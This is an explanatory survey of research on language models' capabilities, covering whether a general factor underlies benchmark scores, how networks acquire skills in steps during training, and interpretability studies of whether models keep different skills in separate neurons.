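Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from a public website in March 2024 and removed models that were too similar to others, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and common-sense reasoning. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

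However, one factor was not enough to describe the scores. To get an acceptable fit, Ilić and Gignac had to add a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allow for extra similarity within three pairs of tests. They did not find the four groups of abilities they had expected from research on people.

The correlations are higher than in people partly because of the tests. Some have thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck, and models don't get tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, not far above the 0.55 to 0.60 that Ilić and Gignac give for the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test. The tests were also quite similar. None measured spatial ability, and nine of the 12 used questions from the same collection, MMLU.

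*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. But an earlier paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks. The number of factors evidently depends in part on which models and tasks researchers include.

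Unlike people, models also vary enormously in size, usually measured by the number of parameters, which are mostly connection weights. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects size. When Kearns accounted for size separately in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the resulting statistical model also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method did.

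Size can create a general factor even if the skills share no machinery. Large department stores sell more kinds of shoes and more kinds of saucepans than small ones, though the two products are unrelated. Similarly, a larger network could have more room for separate arithmetic and history circuits. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor accounts for only about 29% of the variation in that factor, though a curved relationship would account for somewhat more.

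### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

Much of this is because later models tend to do better on every test. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from the scores, the component's share fell to 77%. So a model that was good at mathematics compared with others released around the same time was still likely to be better than them at programming.

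Subtracting the trend doesn't rule out other explanations for why scores rise together. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which may raise scores on many tests. Developers also know which benchmarks others will use to judge their models, so a company that works hard to improve its score on one is likely to work hard on the rest. Some models have also seen test questions during training. Each of these factors could raise several scores at once, whether or not the skills use the same parts of the network.

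Krakauer claims that the general factor has begun to break up. On four benchmarks, excluding science, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the following six months. The share then fell to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that developers had all been scaling up the same approach and then began to specialise.

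The last figure, 64%, comes from only four models, too few for Krakauer to run his significance test. For the previous period, he repeatedly shuffled the scores of the seven models to destroy any real correlation, and the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance would produce such a figure more often with four models. The 64% could therefore reflect a weakened general factor or none at all, and replacing a single model might change it a great deal.

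The evidence for a smaller decline is somewhat better. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two earlier periods, with seven models in each. Those groups are still small, and the tests themselves may have contributed to the decline, because average scores rose from 59% to 80%. When the best models approach full marks, the remaining differences are small and depend more on luck, which weakens correlations even if the models work just as before.

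Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the general factor (the first component) and correlating what was left. Competition mathematics and science still rose together (0.59), while school arithmetic and science moved in opposite directions (−0.80). He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one ability partly by losing some of another.

Removing the first component produces most of the negative correlation among the leftover scores. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so once it is removed, each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that vary equally and always add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. Which benchmarks group together may still be informative, but the negative correlations are weak evidence that learning one skill damages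 another.

### The dispute over a single scale of intelligence

A strong general factor encourages people to rank minds on one scale, with narrow AI below humans and superintelligence above them. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject that scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others. Anyone who wants a single score must decide which tasks to count and how much each matters. One reasonable set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable set might give it a very different score.

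Using humans as the standard does not solve the problem, because a scale based on human strengths will favour minds that resemble ours. People are good at learning languages, for example, but poor at holding many numbers in mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it can combine superhuman performance with mistakes that hardly any person would make. An image classifier may misidentify a picture after a change too small for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither an absurd mistake nor a high IQ test score is enough to establish whether a system has broad ability.

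Haznitrama and colleagues found this kind of pattern in puzzles where the solver fills in the missing piece of a grid. People averaged 81% when the puzzles used pictures, but a small group given letters and symbols instead got only about 44%. AI models generally did better with text than with pictures. Across these puzzles and two other kinds of test, only two of the ten models had trouble in the same conditions as people.

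The argument against a single scale is weaker when comparing similar language models. When scores correlate strongly, the choice of weights makes little difference. If someone split 12 tests, each pair correlating at 0.73, into two sets of six, the models' totals on the two sets would correlate at about 0.94, so both would rank the models in much the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Their case is strongest when people compare different kinds of mind, or when a set of tests leaves out something important. The picture puzzles are one such omission. Models' scores on them had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks, though the sample was tiny.

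Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring breadth without assuming an underlying trait called intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance across a range of tasks, and add that evaluators should look at how its success changes with difficulty. Otherwise a model that fails only on easy tasks could get the same average as one that fails only on hard ones. Someone still has to decide how much each task counts, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to arbitrary weights applies here too.

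### From a general factor to internal parts

A general factor describes differences between individuals, which limits what it can show about how any one of them works inside. Suppose every language model had an equally good mechanism for finding relevant earlier words, and every task depended on it. The mechanism would add nothing to the correlations because the models would not differ in it, so factor analysis would miss the most general part they had. A general factor can also appear without a shared mechanism. Two circuits with no parts in common would produce correlated scores if bigger training budgets improved both.

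The factor is more useful for prediction. With a correlation of 0.73, a model's score on one test accounts for about 53% of the variation in scores on another. So in the earlier example of the developer worried about computer break-ins, poor scores in programming and general reasoning can be good evidence that a model would fail at breaking in. This holds even if separate specialists produce the three abilities, as long as training usually improves them together. The prediction becomes unreliable if someone trains a model intensively on computer intrusion and little else, because that model doesn't resemble the ones that produced the correlation.

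## How neural networks acquire skills during training

Scores on different tests rise together from one language model to the next, but a single model need not acquire all its abilities at the same time. Researchers usually track training by the loss, which measures how badly a network predicts the right answer. Loss tends to fall smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data or training time, a regularity known as a scaling law. Yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a single explanation for both facts in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*.

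### Skills as quanta

Their idea is that predicting text requires a very large number of discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. One quantum might be a fact, and another a procedure for adding numbers. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The last assumption is that their usefulness follows a power law. If k = 1 is the most frequently needed quantum, k = 2 the next and so on, the share of predictions that need the k-th is

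pₖ = 1 / (Z k^(1+α))

where α is a positive number and Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that its loss is b if the network lacks that quantum and a if the network has it. After the network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions for which the network still lacks the right quantum. It is close to the area under the curve 1/(Z x^(1+α)) from n to infinity, which is 1/(αZ n^α). So

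L(n) − a ≈ (b − a) / (αZ n^α)

and the loss that learning could still remove falls roughly as n to the power −α.

With α = 1, the first quantum is needed for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. A network with 10 quanta lacks the right one for 5.8% of predictions, and a network with 100 lacks it for 0.6%, so having ten times as many quanta reduces the loss to about a tenth.

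If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large can hold ten times as many quanta, so loss also falls as network size to the power −α. Extra data helps less, because each new quantum is rarer than the last. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the number of quanta it learns from D examples grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1, a hundred times as much data yields only ten times as many quanta.

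Real language models improve far more slowly than this example suggests. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for model size in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. At that rate, ten times as many quanta would remove only 17% of the remaining loss, and halving that loss would take about 4,200 times as many.

To check that the mechanism could work, researchers built an artificial task with the required structure. Each input contained 100 bits (zeros and ones), and the network had to report whether the number of ones at three particular positions was odd or even, a property called parity. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three positions. How often each version appeared followed a power law. Small networks learned individual versions abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss followed a power law.

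Researchers still use the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training on a limited amount of text, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more expressive type of network should improve faster with scale. Both derivations assume that skills are discrete, so neither is evidence that they are.

### How sudden gains make a smooth curve

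Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much an average loss curve can hide sudden improvements on individual tasks. They trained a small network on 64 two-bit parity tasks. The loss on each task stayed high for a while and then fell suddenly. The average loss, weighted by how common the tasks were, fell much more gradually, with a transition 22.6 times as broad as the median transition for a single task.

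The tenth most common task made up about 2% of the data, so learning it could lower the average by only about 2% of its starting value, however abruptly the network learned it. Dozens of these small drops at different times look like a gradual decline. The network tended to learn more common tasks earlier, with a correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Repeat runs gave weaker correlations, from −0.63 to −0.77, so frequency did not fully determine the order.

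Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, showed why each gain can be so abrupt. In their simplified two-layer model, the strength of a skill is the product of a weight in one layer and a weight in the other. While both weights are tiny, changing either one barely affects the output, so learning is slow. As one grows, the other grows faster. The strength of skill k at time t, as a fraction of its final value, is

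Rₖ(t) = 1 / (1 + c e^(−r pₖ t))

where c depends on the starting weights and r on the speed of learning. This is an S-shaped curve. A skill that is a tenth as common follows the same curve ten times as slowly. After setting one constant to match the first skill, Nam and colleagues could predict when a real two-layer network would acquire the next four. Their model starts with the skills already separated, however, so it explains their timing but not why a network would divide up a task in that way.

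A sudden gain in performance can also follow a long period of hidden progress. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten problems, including the addition of binary numbers. On the addition task, the loss hardly moved for a long time and then fell suddenly. Before it fell, the researchers could already read some of the carried digits from the network's internal activity. In a network that had mastered 16-bit addition, removing this information raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction from the activity had almost no effect.

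### What a network learns next

A common skill may still come late if it is difficult. Minniti and colleagues proposed that a network tends to learn next whichever available quantum has the highest priority, where

priority = demand / conditional complexity

Demand is the share of examples that need the quantum. Conditional complexity is how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network already has. The rule follows from gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. Examples that need the same missing computation push the weights in similar directions, so higher demand means a stronger push. Conditional complexity depends on how far the weights have to move and how effectively the push moves them there.

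Their illustration is a network learning to compute x⁸. Even if every example requires x⁸, learning it directly may be much harder than learning to square a number. Once the network can square, it can compute x⁸ by squaring three times, from x to x², x⁴ and x⁸. Suppose that squaring has a demand of 0.1 and a complexity of 2, while x⁸ has a demand of 0.3 and a complexity of 10. Squaring has the higher priority, 0.05 compared with 0.03, although fewer examples need it. If learning to square reduces the complexity of x⁸ to 3, the priority of x⁸ rises to 0.1.

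Networks don't always build on simpler skills, though. Minniti and colleagues tested pairs of tasks in which a "child" task combined the answer to its "parent" with one further parity. When the child was only 1.1 times as common as the parent, networks learned the parent first in all 96 comparisons. When the child was five times as common, they learned the child first in 73 of the 96, apparently by a direct route. The mix of training data can therefore change how networks solve the same pair of tasks internally.

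They also looked for quanta in a small transformer that turned numerals into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidates from its training record and built a simpler model around them, which matched 84.7% of the transformer's predictions. Treating each candidate as either on or off made the network's learning easier to understand, but the candidates accounted for only about 45 to 53% of the variation in the training signal, compared with 75 to 79% for a method with the same number of components and no such restriction.

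### Domino and geometry models

In the original quantization model, learning one skill doesn't delay another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Physics of Skill Learning* when they trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rare task would have taken ten times as long, but it took only about twice as long. The network began to improve rapidly on the rare task only after it finished learning the common one, a sequence they call the domino effect.

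Their geometry model explains the effect by treating each skill as a direction in the space of all the network's parameters. If θ is the current list of parameters, θ₀ the starting list and tᵢ the direction for skill i, then

skill level sᵢ = (θ − θ₀) · tᵢ

loss = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − sᵢ)²

Under plain gradient descent, skills whose directions are at right angles don't interfere, and a skill that is a tenth as common takes about ten times as long to learn. But developers often use Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each parameter. In an extreme version of Adam, every parameter moves by the same amount, and the training signal determines only whether it goes up or down. The common skill has the stronger signal, so it determines the direction of nearly every parameter until the network has learned it. The rare skill then determines the directions and improves at full speed. Ordinary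 Adam falls between this extreme and plain gradient descent.

The domino model simplifies this further by assuming that skills are learned strictly one after another and that each takes the same time. The tenth skill is therefore complete ten times as far into training as the first, whereas the quantization model predicts a hundred times as far when α = 1. The domino model also predicts that loss falls faster, in proportion to the number of training steps to the power −α rather than −α/(1+α).

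Measurements from language models do not settle whether the quantization model or the domino model is right. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of scaling found an exponent of about 0.34 for model size. Given that value, the quantization model would predict an exponent of 0.25 for data or training steps, and the domino model would predict 0.34. Ziming Liu and colleagues cite two estimates of this second exponent, 0.28 from the original study and 0.37 from a later reanalysis of its results. In their own experiments with parity tasks, the best-performing versions of the Adam optimizer gave exponents between the two models' predictions.

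The geometry model can also represent a network with more skills than parameters. The directions then have to overlap, and learning one skill can help or harm another. Some skills improve for a while and then get worse, which cannot happen in a model where quanta only accumulate.

### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

The original quantization model also leaves out skills that depend on one another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied what this dependence would mean for developers who want a system that does one thing very well and little else (*On the creation of narrow AI*, 2025). They used strings of 64 bits and four simple parity tasks, each with its own four positions. A fifth, composite task was to compute the parity of all 16 positions.

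In one experiment, 40 networks trained on a composite task and four other tasks in equal proportions. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, usually in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. The broader training was far more efficient even though four-fifths of it was on other tasks.

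There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that can already compute the four simple parities only has to combine their four results. Networks with two hidden layers, which can do this in two stages, learned the composite task faster than networks with one. But the single-layer networks also benefited from broad training, so the benefit did not come only from reusing earlier results in a later layer.

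Ziming Liu and colleagues tested whether learning simple skills helps a network learn a task that combines them. Their network learned the parities of two pairs of bits and then, almost immediately, the parity of all four bits. When they changed the third task to use four unrelated bits, learning took much longer. Both four-bit tasks were equally difficult on their own, so the earlier skills must have helped.

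These dependencies may help explain why general-purpose models are often the best at narrow jobs. But Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task fairly contrived, and they note that developers can train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text. Parity is also unusual because someone who knows 15 of the 16 bits can still only guess the answer. With most real skills, partial progress improves performance, which should make them easier to learn on their own.

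### What happens in language models

The mathematics of quanta, the priority rule and the domino effect rest mainly on toy tasks, for which researchers wrote the list of skills. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found some tokens whose loss fell sharply at one size, but most tokens improved at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions need several quanta, though the researchers concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

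They also grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, putting two tokens together if learning from them would change the weights in similar ways. Many groups reflected a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. On a logarithmic plot of group size against rank, the slope was −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. The uncertainty in the slope was at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it.

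A much larger study gives better evidence that language models learn in steps. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The loss on an individual token typically stayed high, fell during a limited period and levelled off. The researchers could reproduce the shape of the overall loss curve from when these falls occurred and one typical shape for a fall. When they gave more weight to texts containing many tokens that a model was about to learn, its loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

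This seems to conflict with the finding that most tokens improve at several model sizes. The method may account for some of the difference, because Wang and colleagues fitted one S-shaped curve to each token, which captures its largest drop in loss and misses smaller ones. Tokens also don't match skills one to one, since predicting a word may take several skills and the same skill may help predict thousands of words. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, came closer to identifying skills by grouping examples whose losses changed together. In both synthetic arithmetic and English text, they found breakthroughs that don't show up in the average loss.

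In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested partly trained models on 53 simple tasks, such as making a noun plural, and 38 combinations, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The models reached 80% accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers instead measured each model against its own best score.

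In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than the simple tasks it contained. This is limited evidence that they built on earlier skills, because the same order could occur without any such benefit. A model that gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get both right only 64% of the time. It would therefore reach 80% on the combined task later even if learning the separate steps had not helped. In the other 22 cases, models learned the combined task before at least one of its parts, so they can sometimes learn a combination without first mastering each step as a separate task.

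### Learning in steps and storing in separate parts

A network can learn skills one at a time without storing them in separate places. Michaud and colleagues conflated the two ideas when they defined a quantum as "an indivisible computational module". Learning curves cannot establish that a quantum is stored separately from the others. Minniti and colleagues explicitly allow several quanta to share the same parameters.

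Sharing parameters can cause a network to learn skills one after another. Ziming Liu and colleagues used the extreme version of Adam to reduce four errors, each ten times less important than the one before. The errors fell at the same pace when each depended on its own parameter, but one after another when each depended on a mixture of all four parameters. In the domino model, giving every skill its own parameters lets the network learn skills in parallel, so the time needed to learn n skills grows in proportion to √n rather than n.

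Ablation tests more directly whether networks store skills separately. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained small networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then pruned them by deleting the neurons that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep. This should have removed the other skill if the two families used different neurons, but often it did not. After pruning as heavily as they could while preserving the wanted skill, and retraining briefly on that skill alone, they could still recover some performance on the other. The amount of overlap varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

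Further training could separate the skills. The researchers trained a network on the wanted tasks while penalising it for the total strength of the connections to and from each neuron, which encouraged it to stop using some neurons. They could then prune more heavily, and the unwanted skill did not return. So the tasks did not require the overlap, which resulted from how the networks had learned.

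Pruning was still a good way to make small specialists. For recognising handwritten even digits, it produced smaller networks from less data than training from scratch or distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. It also beat both methods at specialising Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, in predicting Python code. But after a moderate amount of retraining, deleting parts of the model at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python.

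If the model had kept its Python skills in a distinct set of neurons, choosing carefully what to remove should have helped. However, the importance scores were estimates that only moderately matched the effects of removing parts, and the researchers did not test what else the pruned models could do. They also removed neurons and individual dimensions of the residual stream, so they could have missed skills that occupy separate combinations of neurons, like those in the networks trained on eleven small cognitive tasks.

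## Whether language models keep different skills in different parts

Researchers can look for separate skills more precisely than by pruning if they list the neurons that matter most for each of many tasks and compare the lists. If a model keeps its skills apart, similar tasks should share neurons and dissimilar tasks should not. Switching off the neurons for one kind of task should also leave performance on other kinds mostly intact.

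Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models keep different skills in different parts. Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks and concluded that language models develop a modular organisation like that of the human brain. Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* concluded that the circuits researchers find are either stable across examples of a task or specific to that task, but not both.

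### Attribution patching on a pair of sums

Both teams relied on attribution patching, a method that estimates how much each part of a model contributes to its choice of one answer over another. One of the examples in Han and colleagues uses the prompts "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", whose answers are 101 and 102. The steps are:

1. Run the model on "86 + 15 =" and record the activation of every neuron in its MLP layers just before it answers.
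2. Run the model on "86 + 16 =" and record the same activations.
3. Measure how strongly the model prefers 101 to 102, and calculate each neuron's gradient, which is the rate at which that preference would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly.
4. Multiply the difference between the neuron's two activations by its gradient.
5. Do the same for many other pairs of sums, add up each neuron's scores, and rank the neurons.

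For one neuron and one pair of prompts,

score = (activation on 86 + 15 − activation on 86 + 16) × gradient

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and each extra unit of activation raises the preference for 101 by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that responds very differently to the two prompts but has no effect on the answer scores zero.

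A more direct test, activation patching, reruns the model on one prompt with a single neuron's activation replaced by its activation on the other prompt, then checks how the answer changes. The largest model in the 46-task study has about 2.5 million MLP neurons, so testing them all would take about 2.5 million runs for every pair of prompts. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) showed how to estimate the effects of all the connections in a model from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients.

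The estimates can be poor because a gradient describes a tiny change in activation, and the real change may be large. In a small model that completes documentation for Python code, the estimated effects accounted for only 27% of the variation in the real ones. The rankings were more useful, and Syed and colleagues used them to recover previously identified circuits better, on average, than slower automated methods did.

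Attribution patching also misses any neuron that is equally active on both prompts. For instance, a neuron that detects addition problems might be equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it would score zero even if the model could not add without it. Because the method can miss neurons that both problems depend on, it may make a model look more specialised than it is.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

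Han and colleagues sorted their tasks into four domains, matching each to the human brain network for language, hard problems, physical events or other minds. The language tasks included choosing between singular and plural verbs, and the formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical tasks included deciding whether a rubber duck floats, and the social tasks included judging how someone feels after losing a competition. The six openly available models had between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters.

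For each task, the researchers listed the top 0.1% of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks' lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

When two lists are equally long, an overlap of 12.9% means that about 23% of the neurons on each list are also on the other, and an overlap of 3.0% means that about 6% are. Most of the top neurons for a task are therefore missing from the list for another task in the same domain. But two random lists would share only about 0.1% of their neurons, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

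The researchers then tested the neurons by ablation. While a model worked on one task, they took the top neurons for a different task and replaced their activations with those from the alternative version of the current problem. For example, while the model worked on 86 + 15, they would give the top multiplication neurons their activations from 86 + 16. If addition also depends on those neurons, the model should become more likely to answer 102. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not.

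| Domain | Number of tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The language neurons come closest to being a module, since disrupting them barely affected anything else. Physical reasoning is less separate. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning dominates the overall averages because it has the most tasks and so supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9.

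The losses also depend on the kind of ablation. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from the alternative problem pushes a model towards a particular wrong answer. In one 32-billion-parameter model, setting the neurons to their average activations instead reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains were about 0.6 points, so the neurons were still specialised. But the model could do most of the physical tasks without the information those neurons normally carry.

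The researchers asked this model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons switched off, it got the physics right but made grammatical errors. With its physical-reasoning neurons switched off, it wrote grammatically but drew wrong conclusions. This is a double dissociation, but it comes from a single question, and the researchers had to switch off 5% of the neurons instead of 0.1% to make the effects visible.

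### Whether the tasks produced the pattern

Tasks in the same domain resemble one another in ways unrelated to reasoning. For example, social problems mention people and feelings, while physical problems mention objects and materials. A model might use similar neurons for similar words.

To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 being a perfect match and 0 no better than chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, compared with 0.12 for word counts and 0.39 for the best method based on the meaning of whole sentences. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers accounted for each kind of prompt similarity. The remaining effect was smallest when they accounted for sentence meaning, so the content of the prompts probably explains some of the pattern but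 not all.

Layout might explain some of the rest. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same format, with two worked examples before the question, which could have increased their overlap with one another.

The researchers also analysed GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. On the language tasks, it answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time. On the three kinds of reasoning, it did so only 3% to 9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually favoured the same answer for both versions. Its neuron lists separated language from everything else but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from each other, so the tasks and the method don't produce all four groups in every model. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 has only about 37,000 MLP neurons, which makes its top 0.1% a list of about 37.

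The resemblance to the brain is less certain than the specialisation. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how human brains respond to many of the 46 tasks, so they assigned those tasks to domains using what neuroscientists know about each brain network in general.

### Whole blocks and single neurons

Li and Subramani studied five models with 2 billion to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, working out which of two people receives an object, finding an object's colour in a passage, and two sets of school science questions. They scored the parts of each model with two refinements of attribution patching. One averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts being compared, which helps when the effect of a change is not proportional to its size.

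The researchers asked whether a circuit was consistent, meaning that the same parts mattered across examples of a task, and whether it was specific to its task. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and once with individual MLP neurons.

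Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of the same task. In the median case, the task's circuit included 88.6% of the components selected for a single example with one scoring method, and 78.4% with the other. But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did, by 0.7 points with one scoring method and 5.4 points with the other.

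Circuits made of neurons had the opposite strengths. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 or 26.8 points more than removing another task's, but the task's circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. Removing the neuron circuit for the task about who receives an object, however, did not affect accuracy.

Circuits for different tasks share some components partly because those components are so large. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but rely on different neurons inside it. One of the shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, while the other two attended to the relevant words in every task. Li and Subramani treat this as preliminary evidence of general-purpose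 machinery.

### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies largely agree about neurons. Both found that removing a task's important neurons does much less damage to unrelated tasks. Han and colleagues also found that the neurons for all four domains lay mostly in the same middle and later layers, with language neurons in the early layers too. Comparing whole MLP blocks in Han and colleagues' models would therefore probably show heavy overlap, as Li and Subramani found in their study.

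The two teams combined examples differently, which explains much of the apparent conflict over consistency. Han's team added up each neuron's scores across all the examples and ranked the neurons by total. Over 100 sums, a neuron that scores 10 on 20 of them and 0 on the rest totals 200, while a neuron that scores 1 on every sum totals 100. The first neuron ranks higher, but Li and Subramani's rule would exclude it from a circuit because it matters in fewer than half of the examples. A high rank by total score therefore doesn't mean that the model uses a neuron every time it does the task.

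The 4% figure is also less damaging than it sounds. In a model with 300,000 MLP neurons, the top 10% for a typical example is 30,000 neurons. About 4% of those, or 1,200, belong to the recurring circuit, and the other 28,800 vary more from one example to the next. If the selections were random, practically no neuron would appear in half of them. Removing the recurring neurons also makes the model considerably worse at the task. These results are consistent with a task having a small, fairly stable core of neurons, along with many others that matter only for particular examples.

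Li and Subramani's tasks were mostly unrelated, so they could show that neurons are specific to a task but not whether similar tasks form a domain. The one closely related pair, two sets of science questions, did share neurons. Han's team had many tasks in each domain, but all their models were much larger than any of Li and Subramani's. Larger models may have room for more specialised neurons, or for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

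Researchers still disagree about how much a list of neurons explains. Li and Subramani's two scoring methods often selected different parts for the same task, and the resulting neuron circuits overlapped by only 16%. If two reasonable methods give such different results, neither list is a reliable inventory of what the model uses, even if removing the neurons on either list harms performance on the right task.

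### Grammar and reasoning

Neuroscientists distinguish getting the form of language right from using language to reason or recall facts. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the same division in five models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. They used five tasks that tested form, such as making an invented noun plural, and five that tested reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they found the smallest set of top-ranked connections between components that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

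The circuits for different grammar tasks did not overlap heavily, as they would be expected to if a model had one region for grammar. The median overlap was 15% between two grammar tasks, 11% between two reasoning or knowledge tasks, and 11% between one task of each kind. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone".

They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with everything corrupted, a circuit for one form task typically scored 0.11 on another form task. Circuits for reasoning or knowledge tasks typically scored 0.14 on each other's tasks. Circuits run on tasks from the other group typically scored between 0.01 and 0.05. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could do them, all five form tasks fell into one group.

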